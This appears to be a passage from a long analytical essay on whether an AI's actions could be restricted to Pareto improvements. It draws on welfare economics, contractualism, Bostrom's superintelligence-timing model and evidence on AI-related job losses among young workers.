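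In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler replies that large wealth ratios can coexist with high living standards for everyone. In this model, that reply works as long as $s$ is below 1. If the billionaires and the poor all become a thousand times richer, each of them gains and nobody's rank changes. People who care only about rank are no better or worse off, so they have no grounds to object. The reply fails when people want power over others, as Drexler concedes.

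Envy explains only some of these losses. Markey-Towler points out that people have to outbid one another for scarce things such as places at elite schools, and that concentrated wealth brings political power. If Ben's neighbours become rich and his rent doubles, he is worse off even if he wishes them well. A designer who wants to ignore envy would still have to count material losses like Ben's higher rent.

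### Ignoring what people want for others

Economists rarely worry about people like Gregg. Cederborg observes that an economist who calls a policy a Pareto improvement has left out anyone who wants heretics to burn in hell. Mori (2026) notes in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* that the usual models give each person a utility that depends only on their own consumption. AI designers would have to make this exclusion explicit and defend it.

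The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a version of it in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what we have and do ourselves, from external preferences, about what other people should have. He argued that if a utilitarian counts external preferences, how much a person gets depends on how much others like or respect them. Mori cites a related complaint by the economist Paul Milgrom that if Ada cares about Chloe's consumption, adding up their utilities counts Chloe's consumption twice.

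Both arguments concern sums, but a Pareto filter doesn't add anything up. It gives a hostile preference a veto, which is a different problem from giving it extra weight. To deny Gregg the veto, a designer has to claim that Gregg has no authority over Jeff's life, a principle of political morality that Gregg rejects.

Under the principle Mori calls individual sovereignty, if two options differ only in what happens to one person, society should rank them as that person does. He also assumes that each person's preferences divide neatly into a part about their own life and a part about other people's, and that society ranks risky options by expected utility. From these assumptions, he proves that society must maximise a weighted sum of people's self-regarding utilities, and that what people want for others can affect only the weights.

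If an AI's filter counts only self-regarding preferences, the cycle in the book example disappears. Prude would rather not read the book and Lewd would rather read it, so the AI may fetch it for Lewd. But it may not give the book to Prude, even though both men would prefer that to Lewd reading it. Mori accepts this result and gives up the weak Pareto principle, under which an option that everyone prefers is better. The result is more awkward for a Pareto requirement, since much of its appeal was that it was based on what everyone wanted.

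The repair also ignores generous preferences. Mori begins with a wealthy person who supports higher taxes on the wealthy out of concern for fairness. The tax would reduce his own consumption, so an AI that ignored other-regarding preferences would have to block it, even if everyone who paid it had voted for it. Counting these preferences also has a drawback. Mori reports a 2026 result by Eden and Piacquadio for a model where people care about both their own consumption and everybody's. In that model, any social ranking that rises with each person's full utility depends almost entirely on what people want for society and hardly at all on what they want for themselves.

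It isn't always clear which preferences are about a person's own life. Mori mentions school choice, where a pupil may want a school because of who else goes there. A white parent in a segregated town who objects to Black pupils at the local school might describe this as a preference about his own child's education. The AI would need a rule for rejecting that description while accepting the same one from a parent who wants her deaf child to have deaf classmates.

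### Ignoring only hostility

John Harsanyi made a narrower proposal, which would exclude only antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, so the wealthy man's support for the tax would count. He argued that utilitarians count people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't require helping him to hurt another.

It is hard to decide which preferences are antisocial. A woman who wants her brother's killer to stay in prison wants another person to fare badly, but few people would call her malicious. Bob would say that he wants justice too. An AI that counts her objection and ignores his is making a moral judgment that murder deserves punishment and heresy doesn't. Most people would agree with that judgment, but some countries still have laws that punish heresy or blasphemy.

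The commenter similarly suggested that people could object to Dave's knuckle-cracking because it annoys them, but not because they want Dave to be unhappy. Cederborg answered that Gregg could demand a particular treatment for heretics without mentioning their unhappiness, and that Bob's complaint is about the AI's conduct. He also constructed a case in which neither side wishes anyone harm. Ancient Egyptian builders pulled down a temple and used its stones for a newer one, which also fell into ruin. Intef believes that anyone with the power to restore the older temple must do so, while Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Each would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. Either demand alone would be trivial to meet, but the stones can go into only one temple.

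### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg's own fix depends on whom a preference is about, not on whether it is hostile. He wants every person to have meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. In his example, a man called Dave likes to crack his knuckles, everyone else wants him to stop liking it, and the AI could make that change without side effects. An AI that did what the group wanted would change him, but one with Cederborg's feature would leave him alone, because Dave would refuse to let it adopt that preference.

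The feature would take away Gregg's power over Jeff, and Prude's over Lewd, without the AI having to judge anyone's motives. Cederborg argues that everyone can have this influence at once without contradiction, because it is influence over which preferences the AI adopts, not over what happens. He claims only that the feature is necessary for safety, not sufficient, and admits that its definition leaves many borderline cases.

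Some of those cases are common. The killer could refuse to let the AI adopt his victim's sister's wish that he stay in prison. He walks free if his refusal is final, and otherwise someone has to decide when other people's interest in him outweighs his own. Chloe's wish for quiet at night concerns both her own sleep and her neighbour's drumming. The repair changes nothing for Intef and Ahmose, because their preferences are about stones.

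| Objection to what an AI might do | Ignoring preferences about others | Ignoring antisocial preferences | Each person's say over preferences about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregg objects to help for Jeff | Ignored | Ignored, unless it counts as justice | Ignored if Jeff refuses it |
| Prude objects to Lewd getting the book | Ignored | Counts, unless it counts as malice | Ignored if Lewd refuses it |
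| A sister objects to her brother's killer going free | Ignored, unless she is in danger | Counts, unless it counts as revenge | Depends on how much say the killer has |
| Ahmose objects to rebuilding the older temple | Ignored, unless worship there is part of his own life | Counts | Counts |
| Ben objects because his neighbours' wealth raises his rent | Counts | Counts | Counts |

The three rules disagree about the middle rows, and a designer who picked one would be deciding how far a person's authority over their own life extends, who deserves punishment, and whether everyone has obligations toward sacred things. Ignoring preferences about others comes closest to making the Pareto requirement workable, because it removes four of the five objections in most cases. But it relies on a fairly strict liberalism that Gregg, Prude and Ahmose don't share.

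### Leaving people out

Designers could instead stop counting the people who can't be satisfied. Cederborg warns that the outcome then depends heavily on who remains. Suppose an AI counts only two people, one who wants heretics to suffer and regards half of humanity as heretics, and an altruist who wants people's lives to go well on average. In a population of a hundred, raising the welfare of the fifty believers by 10 each and lowering that of the fifty heretics by 4 each increases the average by 3, so both of the people who count approve.

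Leaving out only Bob would be much safer, because the heretics would still count and could block their own punishment. But Bob also has interests in his body, home and family. An AI that didn't count him at all could take his house to build a road and still call the road a Pareto improvement. If it ignored only his objection to unpunished heretics, it would have to leave him as well housed as before.

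## Does unanimous agreement count when people disagree about the risks?

An AI can't be certain how a plan will turn out. So even if designers settle whose objections count, they still have to decide whether the AI should look for people whose prospects the plan worsens or people who end up worse off because of it.

Suppose an AI has a treatment for the 1,000 residents of a town, each of whom would otherwise live another 40 years. It will give 999 of them five extra healthy years and kill one, and nobody can tell in advance who will die. The treatment is a Pareto improvement *ex ante*, or judged by what people can expect beforehand, because each resident has a 99.9% chance of gaining five years and a 0.1% chance of losing 40, an average gain of almost five years. It isn't a Pareto improvement *ex post*, or judged by what each person in fact gets, because one resident will die 40 years early.

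### Judging by prospects or by results

An ex post filter would block the treatment even if all 1,000 residents asked for it. It would also block an ambulance service, because an ambulance will eventually hit and kill someone who would otherwise have lived. An ex ante filter allows both, and its defenders can argue that it gives people what they would choose for themselves.

Philosophers have argued about this choice within contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. Under contractualism, whether an act is right depends on whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles behind it. Like the Pareto test, the theory considers each person's objection separately instead of adding objections up. In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), Aaron James describes a dilemma. If people may object on the basis of actual outcomes, most public policy becomes hard to justify. If they may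 object only on the basis of expected outcomes, it's unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante side. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Before the outcomes are known, the second vaccine is the better prospect for every child, so Frick thinks we may choose it, although about a thousand children will die.

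The same reasoning seems to allow scientists to draw lots and kill the loser in an experiment that saves many others, because before the draw, the plan improves everyone's chances of survival. Frick answers that a plan must be justifiable to each person at every stage. Once the scientists have drawn a name, they can't justify the next step to the person they are about to kill. The doctors in the town never reach such a stage, because they never knowingly give the treatment to the resident it will kill.

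A capable AI might know in advance whom a treatment will harm. Suppose the treatment kills whoever carries a rare gene, and the AI has read everyone's genome and knows that the carrier is Chloe. Based on what the residents know, the treatment is still an improvement for all of them, but the AI knows that Chloe would lose forty years of life. If designers tell the AI to use the residents' information, it may give Chloe a drug that it knows will kill her. If they tell it to use its own information, an AI could keep the treatment permissible by not reading the genomes. As the AI gets better at prediction, an ex ante filter also behaves more like an ex post one. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, lists a similar complaint, that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are.

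Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve reject the ex ante standard altogether in *Decide As You Would with Full Information!* (2013). Suppose we would refuse the treatment if we knew that it would kill Chloe, and likewise for Ben and every other resident. Then we already know that we would refuse if we had all the facts, and not knowing the victim's name is no reason to accept. A utilitarian can reply that he would accept one death even if he knew the name. That reply isn't open to an AI with a Pareto filter, which would refuse whichever of the 1,000 residents was going to die. Its defenders would have to say that a fair chance of gaining is itself worth something, even to the person who turns out to lose.

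An ex ante filter would give nothing to dead residents' families either. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices are owed compensation. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they live with. An AI could then permit ambulances and still take the pedestrian's death seriously, but it would have to make an interpersonal comparison to decide whether the pedestrian's objection outweighs those of patients who would otherwise wait longer.

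### Two blocs that both expect to win

The residents agreed about the odds. Suppose instead that two blocs disagree about who would win a race to build superintelligence. The winner would get 10 and the loser −20, and both would get 0 if they didn't race. Each bloc gives itself an 80% chance of winning, so each expects $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = +4$ from racing. Both want to race, which makes the race an ex ante Pareto improvement. An AI that sought such improvements would help to start it, even though the payoffs add up to −10 whoever wins.

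We can see the problem without that sum, which weighs one bloc's payoff against the other's. A bloc gains on average only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds. Two rivals can't both have a chance that high, so at least one of them is wrong to think the race is good for it.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin objects that the Pareto principle treats such cases like any other agreement. It doesn't distinguish people who share a preference and the reasons for it from people who share only the preference. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. But people often agree for different reasons without anyone being wrong. Ada may want a park for running and Ben for the birds, and an AI would be foolish to refuse to build it. The race is different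 because the blocs disagree both about who should win and about who will, and the two disagreements cancel out, leaving them in agreement.

Economists have proposed several ways to restrict the principle. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler required society to respect unanimity only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to the events that matter. They showed that society then uses a weighted sum of people's utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and a weighted average of their beliefs. A planner who gave the two blocs' beliefs equal weight would put each bloc's chance of winning at 50% and expect −5 for each, and so would reject the race.

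Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed the *no-betting* condition in 2014. It requires everyone to prefer the change given their own beliefs. There must also be a single set of probabilities under which everyone would expect to gain, though nobody has to hold those probabilities. The race fails this condition because there is no probability of one bloc winning at which both blocs would expect to gain. If the loser got −5 instead of −20, both would expect to gain at any probability between one-third and two-thirds, and the race would pass.

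A 2016 paper by Danan and colleagues uses a *common-taste* condition, under which unanimity counts only if people rank the relevant outcomes alike. The blocs rank them differently because each wants to win. They would rank them alike if they ran a joint project that gave each bloc 10 if it worked and −20 if it failed.

The table compares these rules. In both races, each bloc puts its own chance of winning at 80%. In the joint project, one bloc puts the chance of success at 80% and the other at 90%.

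| When unanimity counts | Race: 10 or −20 | Race: 10 or −5 | Joint project: both get 10 or both get −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Improvement | Improvement | Improvement |
| Only with the same probabilities | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Only if some single belief would favour everyone | Not an improvement | Improvement | Improvement |
| Only if people rank the outcomes alike | No verdict | No verdict | Improvement |

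Where a rule neither approves nor rejects a project, a planner may still decide for itself. A planner that averaged the blocs' beliefs about the joint project would approve it. An AI that uses the rule as a filter would presumably have to refuse, because it acts only on what the rule approves. The no-betting condition seems to suit a Pareto requirement best, since it stops the worst race without comparing the blocs' payoffs. But none of these restrictions protects people who are all wrong in the same way. If the joint project really has a 30% chance of working and both blocs overestimate that chance, both will agree to it, and every rule that applies will approve it.

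### When people reserve judgment

Many people would not put a single number on their chances. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives each person a range of plausible probabilities, and a person calls one option at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under every probability in that range. Danan and colleagues showed earlier that when such people's tastes are sufficiently varied, the ordinary Pareto principle allows the planner to use only probabilities that everyone with a positive weight finds plausible. If people's ranges don't overlap, the planner has to give somebody's interests no weight.

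Kurata and Nakamura add a rule they also use for people who are unsure of their own tastes. If nobody thinks one option is at least as good as another, the planner mustn't think so either. They show why the rule fails here with an example in which two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare the status quo, worth 0 to each, with a reform. In one state of the world the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other the payoffs are swapped. Both think the probability of the first state is between 20% and 80%. At 80% Ann expects +10 from the reform, so she can't conclude that the status quo is at least as good. Bob can't either, because he expects +10 at 20%. The rule therefore forbids the planner to conclude it. But the reform's average payoff to them is −20 in either state, so a planner that weighs them equally must prefer the status quo.

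This is spurious unanimity even though Ann and Bob have the same range, because each relies on a different part of it. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when tastes vary, the rule implies that either everyone whose tastes count has the same single probability or only one person's tastes count.

The repaired rule applies only where people rank the outcomes alike. Suppose the reform now gives both politicians 30 in the first state and −70 in the second. It's then worthwhile only if the first state has a probability of at least 70%. Ann thinks the probability is between 60% and 80%, and Bob thinks it's between 20% and 30%, so neither is sure that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. The common-taste condition alone would let a planner adopt 80%, the most optimistic figure anyone holds, and approve the reform. The repaired rule also requires the planner to consider a weighted average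 for every combination of the individuals' probabilities. For 60% and 30%, the planner must consider some figure between them, and the reform isn't worthwhile at any such figure. An AI bound by this rule couldn't justify a risky plan by dropping the pessimists' estimates.

Kurata and Nakamura also examine two weaker conditions for people who are unsure of their tastes but share the same probabilities. Under Non-Reversal, if everyone strictly prefers one option, the planner must not rank the other at least as high, but may leave the two unranked. Under Pareto Incomparability, if nobody can compare two options, the planner must not rank them, so an AI couldn't settle a choice that everyone found too hard. If designers applied Non-Reversal to the two blocs, who disagree about probabilities, even this mild condition would stop a planner from concluding that not racing is better.

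### An AI that settles the bet

Disagreement about facts can also change whom an AI serves. Andrew Critch showed this in 2017 for an AI with two owners who have different beliefs and want a plan that is Pareto optimal by their own expectations. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the weights on their interests at the start, and let $P_A(o)$ and $P_B(o)$ be the probabilities they gave to what the AI later observes, $o$. Each owner's expectation uses that owner's probabilities, so the observation $o$ contributes

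$$w_A P_A(o)\,u_A + w_B P_B(o)\,u_B$$

to the total that the plan maximises. The best plan makes this as large as possible for every $o$. Once the AI has seen $o$, it acts as if the weights were $w_A P_A(o)$ and $w_B P_B(o)$, so whoever predicted better counts for more.

Suppose the AI will divide some resources between A and B after ten tests of a new reactor. They start with equal weights, and both have logarithmic utility. A thinks each test has an 80% chance of success, and B thinks it has a 40% chance. Every success doubles A's weight relative to B's, and every failure divides it by three. After eight successes and two failures, A's weight is about 28 times B's, and B receives about 3% of the resources.

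Both owners would have chosen this plan over an equal split, because each expected to predict better than the other. But no single forecast would make both of them expect to gain from replacing the equal split, since an equal split gives the largest total utility whatever happens in the tests. The change would therefore fail the no-betting condition. It's hard to see why B should lose nearly all of the AI's help for being wrong about reactors, even if one could say that B made a bet and lost. Harsanyi's fixed weights avoid this result only because his theorem assumes that people agree about probabilities.

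### A gamble with everyone's life

Superintelligence might put everyone in the position of the town's residents, except that they would all survive or all die together. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that developing it may be worth the risk even if the odds of disaster are high. He compares this to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

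His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability $x$ of disaster, launching raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

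Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls while people wait. If it starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. Valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years. In a more detailed model, where safety research goes fastest once developers have the finished system to study, the best plan is often to move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

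These are averages, but a Pareto requirement applies to each person. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Applying his formulas to people with different life expectancies gives a sense of how their interests conflict. The figures in the 40-year row are his.

| Years left without AI | Highest acceptable risk if success gives 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 20 years | Best wait if a 20% risk falls by a tenth a year |
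|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95.7% | 25% | 4 years |
| 40 | 97.1% | 33% | 8 months |
| 5 | 99.6% | 80% | None |

If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and a successful launch would bring 1,400 years of life, all three people should accept almost any risk. For anyone who wants only a longer life, launching would then be an ex ante Pareto improvement on a world without superintelligence. But if AI is coming anyway, the Pareto test can't settle when to launch, because neither launching now nor waiting four years is a Pareto improvement on the other. Someone with five years left has about a 55% chance of dying during the wait, while someone with sixty years left would do better by waiting.

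Unanimous agreement can't justify the launch either if people go by their own estimates of the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whom Bostrom answers, regard disaster as nearly certain. Someone who puts the risk at 99% expects 14 years of life if the launch goes ahead and 40 if it doesn't, and one such person is enough to veto it. The no-betting condition doesn't remove that veto, because it also requires everyone to prefer the change given their own beliefs.

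An average can also rise while most people lose. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked why we should assume everybody would get the longer life. Suppose the risk is 30% and only one person in ten receives the treatment. Average life expectancy rises from 40 years to about 123, but for the other nine it falls from 40 years to 28.

Another commenter, cousin_it, objected that the model omits outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If every failure meant 1,400 years of a life as bad as life after success would be good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 49%.

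Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that counting years of life leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. It's like scheduling surgery without asking the patient. Bostrom replied that one can analyse a patient's options without taking the decision away, and that wanting one's parents to live is a reason to launch earlier. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, pointed out that by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have staked the human future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies and doesn't endorse it as the whole truth.

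The results depend heavily on that view. One commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live about 1,008 years, down from 1,120. The same commenter found that one delay in Bostrom's main table should be about 31 years instead of 14, which doesn't affect his general pattern.

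Bostrom notes that his probability of disaster could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. A commenter then imagined killing 97% of people at random so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. In the simple model this is worth as much as a 97% risk of killing everyone, and the commenter argued that it's better for anyone who cares about the future, because the survivors could have children. Yet nearly everyone would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model shows when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that actively killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the lottery gives people equal chances but radically unequal results. Under an ex ante Pareto filter that measured welfare by years of life, neither difference would count, and the lottery would pass as easily as the launch.

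## Can compensation or an "almost everyone" clause make the rule workable?

Suppose an AI finds a cure for a disease that two million people manage with an expensive drug. The cure would be worth £5,000 to each patient, or £10 billion in all. It would also make Hugo's £300 million patent on the drug worthless. A strict Pareto filter would stop the AI from releasing the cure, because Hugo would be worse off.

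The filter would let the cure through if somebody paid Hugo £300 million, or £150 per patient. But any payment between £300 million and the cure's full value of £10 billion leaves nobody worse off, so Hugo could use his veto to hold out for nearly £10 billion. If the patients lost a tenth of the cure's value to a year of haggling, that £1 billion would be over three times the loss Hugo was trying to avoid. The payment would also give him a right he never had, since a patent stops people from copying a drug, not from inventing a better one.

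Cases like Hugo's are common. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, observe that an entrepreneur is generally worse off when someone else's innovation wins the market. They conclude that strict Pareto improvements are very hard to find if we count every person. A designer who wants the AI to release cures has to arrange to pay the losers, settle for the possibility of paying them, or accept that some people will lose.

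### When the winners can pay

Korinek and Stiglitz ask when a technology that replaces workers can leave everyone better off. Suppose workers earn 60 and innovators earn 40. A new machine raises the total from 100 to 110 but cuts wages to 45, so innovators now earn 65. If moving money costs nothing, taxing innovators 15 and giving it to the workers brings the workers back to 60 and leaves innovators with 10 more than before. When markets work well and transfers are free, a larger total always makes such compensation possible. But Korinek and Stiglitz stress that it may not happen, and they think workers who expect no compensation are rational to resist the machine, as the Luddites did.

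Transfers usually cost something, because taxes can discourage work and investment. If only half of what the innovators give up reaches the workers, they must give up 30 to deliver 15, and they have gained only 25. If $L$ is what the workers lose, $G$ is what the innovators gain and $r$ is the fraction of each unit that arrives, everyone can come out ahead only if

$$rG > L.$$

Here, more than 60% of the money transferred has to reach the workers. If the machine had raised the total to 150 and wages had still fallen to 45, the innovators would have gained 65, and any share above 23% would have been enough.

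When markets work badly, even free transfers may not be enough. Korinek and Stiglitz's example is farming in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Better methods made food prices collapse, and farm incomes with them. Farmers couldn't borrow the money to move to the cities, and they stopped buying what city workers made, so both groups lost. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest this as one interpretation of the Great Depression.

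Korinek and Stiglitz are fairly optimistic that compensation can work for AI, though they can't rule out that transfers will cost too much. In their model of machines that substitute perfectly for workers, the long-run gains go to the owners of things in fixed supply, such as land. A government can tax those gains without shrinking the supply. Where it can't make direct payments, it can change the length of patents and tax capital, which works if owners supply nearly as much capital after the tax as before.

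They also reject the idea that compensation is a favour to the losers. People who didn't yet know whether they would be workers or innovators would have wanted insurance against machines taking their jobs, with the winners paying the losers. Nobody sold that insurance, partly because it's hard to write a contract about something no one has invented. By the time AI was a recognisable risk, the premium would already have been high, and paying it would have made workers worse off.

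### What trade policy paid

Economists have long defended free trade on the ground that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. In 1962 the United States set up Trade Adjustment Assistance to provide some of this compensation, offering retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs to imports. Officials approved no workers' petitions in the programme's first seven years.

Later payments were small compared with the losses. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, when imports from China were growing fast. For every $1,000 of extra imports per worker, household wage income fell by about $550 per working-age adult, while government transfers of all kinds rose by about $58 per person. The assistance programme accounted for about 23 cents of that $58. The transfers seem to have replaced roughly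 a tenth of the lost wages, though the wage and transfer figures have slightly different denominators and leave out what households saved on cheaper goods. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

In each of these cases, the imports came first and the payment depended on later politics. An advantage of writing compensation into the rule is that an AI bound by a Pareto filter would have to secure the payment before it acted, though it would also have to know whom to pay.

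### Who is losing from AI

The clearest sign of harm so far is among young workers, though economists disagree about its cause. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied payroll records covering millions of Americans up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But since November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

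Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, which makes compensation harder to arrange. Unlike a dismissed worker, a graduate whom nobody hired has no former wage to replace and no employer who can confirm the loss. Irene Chang, an engineering graduate interviewed for KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), had sent about 450 applications and received no offers. She thinks AI may be part of the reason, but no one can tell her whether any of those employers would have hired her without it.

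Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains much more of the fall in junior hiring than AI does. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners who aren't in the office, so they prefer people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler used 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from four English-speaking countries. When they tested AI exposure and remote work separately, each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. But the occupations most exposed to AI are mostly also the most exposed to remote work. When they tested both together, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often until they couldn't distinguish it from zero.

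Brynjolfsson and his co-authors report that their gap persists when they control for remote work and appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. They also report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll records do. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, don't rule out strong effects of AI. A more recent International Monetary Fund study of job postings in 19 Asian economies did allow for remote work. It found that demand for workers in exposed jobs had fallen by nearly 10% relative to other jobs, according to The Indian Express' *IMF data shows hiring trends across Asia fell 10% in AI-exposed roles*.

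Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in American unemployment figures for June to August 2026, when new graduates start looking for work. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one. This is good evidence against a wave of graduate unemployment, but weaker evidence that nobody has lost. A graduate who hoped to write software and now serves coffee counts as employed, though she is probably worse off than she would have been.

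Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both experienced and entry-level workers over the next two years, and to reduce entry-level hiring significantly more. These are predictions, and managers may be repeating what they have read. But they were also about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI in place of a new recruit when the job required judgment. This suggests that the losses would fall mainly on people whose first jobs consist of routine tasks.

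A compensation fund would have to act on this evidence before economists had settled the dispute. If it paid without waiting for proof and remote work was to blame, it would compensate people whom AI hadn't harmed. If it waited and AI was to blame, people AI had harmed would go unpaid. Asking employers would not help much. Financial Express' *IMF warns, AI could hit 40% of jobs worldwide* reports that American employers attributed 116,175 job cuts to AI in the first eight months of 2026, but it also describes a suspicion that some firms blame AI for cuts they are making to save money. If the fund charged those firms, they would have a reason to blame something else.

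A government could avoid having to decide why each person is unemployed by supporting every young person who is out of work. This would miss underemployed graduates, such as those serving coffee, and would pay many people who had lost nothing. But it might still come closer to a Pareto improvement than a fund that required proof of what caused each loss.

### When the winners could pay but don't

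In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed tests that don't require anyone to be paid. Kaldor, writing about the repeal of the Corn Laws, counted a change as an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. He thought that whether they should actually pay was a political question. Hicks counted a change as an improvement if the losers couldn't afford to pay the winners to give it up.

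Hugo's case passes because the patients could pay him £300 million out of their £10 billion gain. The AI may then release the cure without paying him anything. A Pareto filter would have protected him, but this test only subtracts his loss from the patients' gain.

That subtraction is aggregation, and it also requires an interpersonal comparison. Suppose an AI could turn a fishing harbour into a marina. Ten yacht owners would each gain £20,000 and forty fishermen would each lose £4,000, half a year's income. The gains come to £200,000 and the losses to £160,000, so the marina passes. But the calculation assumes that a pound matters as much to a yacht owner as to a fisherman. If it matters at least 1.25 times as much to the fishermen, the marina produces no net gain. The Pareto test would have avoided this comparison by making the yacht owners compensate the fishermen.

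Hicks later suggested that if a society always followed this kind of rule, almost everyone would probably be better off after a long enough time, because people who lost from one change would gain from another. An AI that kept automating the same kinds of work would not spread the losses in that way.

### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that the test can also give contradictory results. Suppose Ada has two loaves of bread and Ben has one bottle of wine. An AI could turn part of a wheat field into a vineyard, which would leave Ada with one loaf and Ben with two bottles. Both would rather have one loaf and one bottle than two of the same thing.

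| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| With the wheat field | 2 loaves | 1 bottle |
| With the vineyard | 1 loaf | 2 bottles |
| With the vineyard, if Ben paid Ada a bottle | 1 loaf, 1 bottle | 1 bottle |
| With the wheat field again, if Ada paid Ben a loaf | 1 loaf | 1 loaf, 1 bottle |

Planting the vineyard passes Kaldor's test. Ben could give Ada a bottle, which would make her better off than she was with two loaves and leave him with the one bottle he started with. But Ben doesn't have to give her the bottle, so Ada ends up with one loaf. Ploughing up the vineyard and planting wheat would then pass too, because Ada would gain a loaf that she could give to Ben, making him better off than he was with two bottles. An AI that used the test as an aim would keep switching the field between grapes and wheat.

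The verdict flips because the value of a bottle depends on who already has one. Actual compensation would have stopped the cycle. If Ben had given Ada the bottle, she would have a loaf and a bottle. As long as Ben prefers a bottle to a loaf, no division of two loaves and one bottle would then leave both at least as well off.

Scitovsky proposed that a change should count only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails it. This doesn't settle the vineyard case, and W. M. Gorman showed in 1955 that a series of changes can each pass the stricter test and still lead back to the start. Reversals can't happen when the new technology allows better combinations of welfare than the old one did, whatever the distribution. Korinek and Stiglitz describe this situation for well-functioning markets where transfers cost nothing to make, but those are also the conditions in which actually paying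 people is easiest.

### How many is "almost everyone"?

The remaining way to loosen the rule is to tolerate some losers. Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* does this with the word "almost", which may be exact enough for a shared political aim. But an AI that has to accept or reject plans needs specific limits on how many people may lose and how much each may lose.

Suppose a city has a million residents. A reservoir would flood 1,000 people's homes, costing them £50,000 each, and benefit the other 999,000 by £1,000 each. A new traffic system would slow 200,000 people's journeys, costing them £20 each, and benefit the other 800,000 by £200 each.

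| Rule | Reservoir | Traffic system |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may lose | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| At most 1% of people may lose | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Nobody may lose more than £100 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Losers receive full payment | Allowed, at about £50 per winner | Allowed, at £5 per winner plus the cost of 200,000 payments |

A limit on the number of losers ignores how badly they lose. Under the 1% rule, a plan can ruin one person if 99 others gain a penny each. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand means that 999 others must gain a penny, but the designer has still decided that other people's gains can justify ruining someone. For a plan that affects the whole world, 1% is about 80 million people. Even one in 100,000 allows 80,000 losers, roughly the number of Sámi in northern Europe, so the AI could destroy a whole people's way of life without exceeding the limit.

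A limit on the size of each loss protects people better, as long as it applies to the combined effect of everything the AI does and not to each decision separately. If each decision may cost a person up to 5% of their income, fourteen decisions can cut it by more than half. The AI would have to keep a running total for each person against a fixed baseline.

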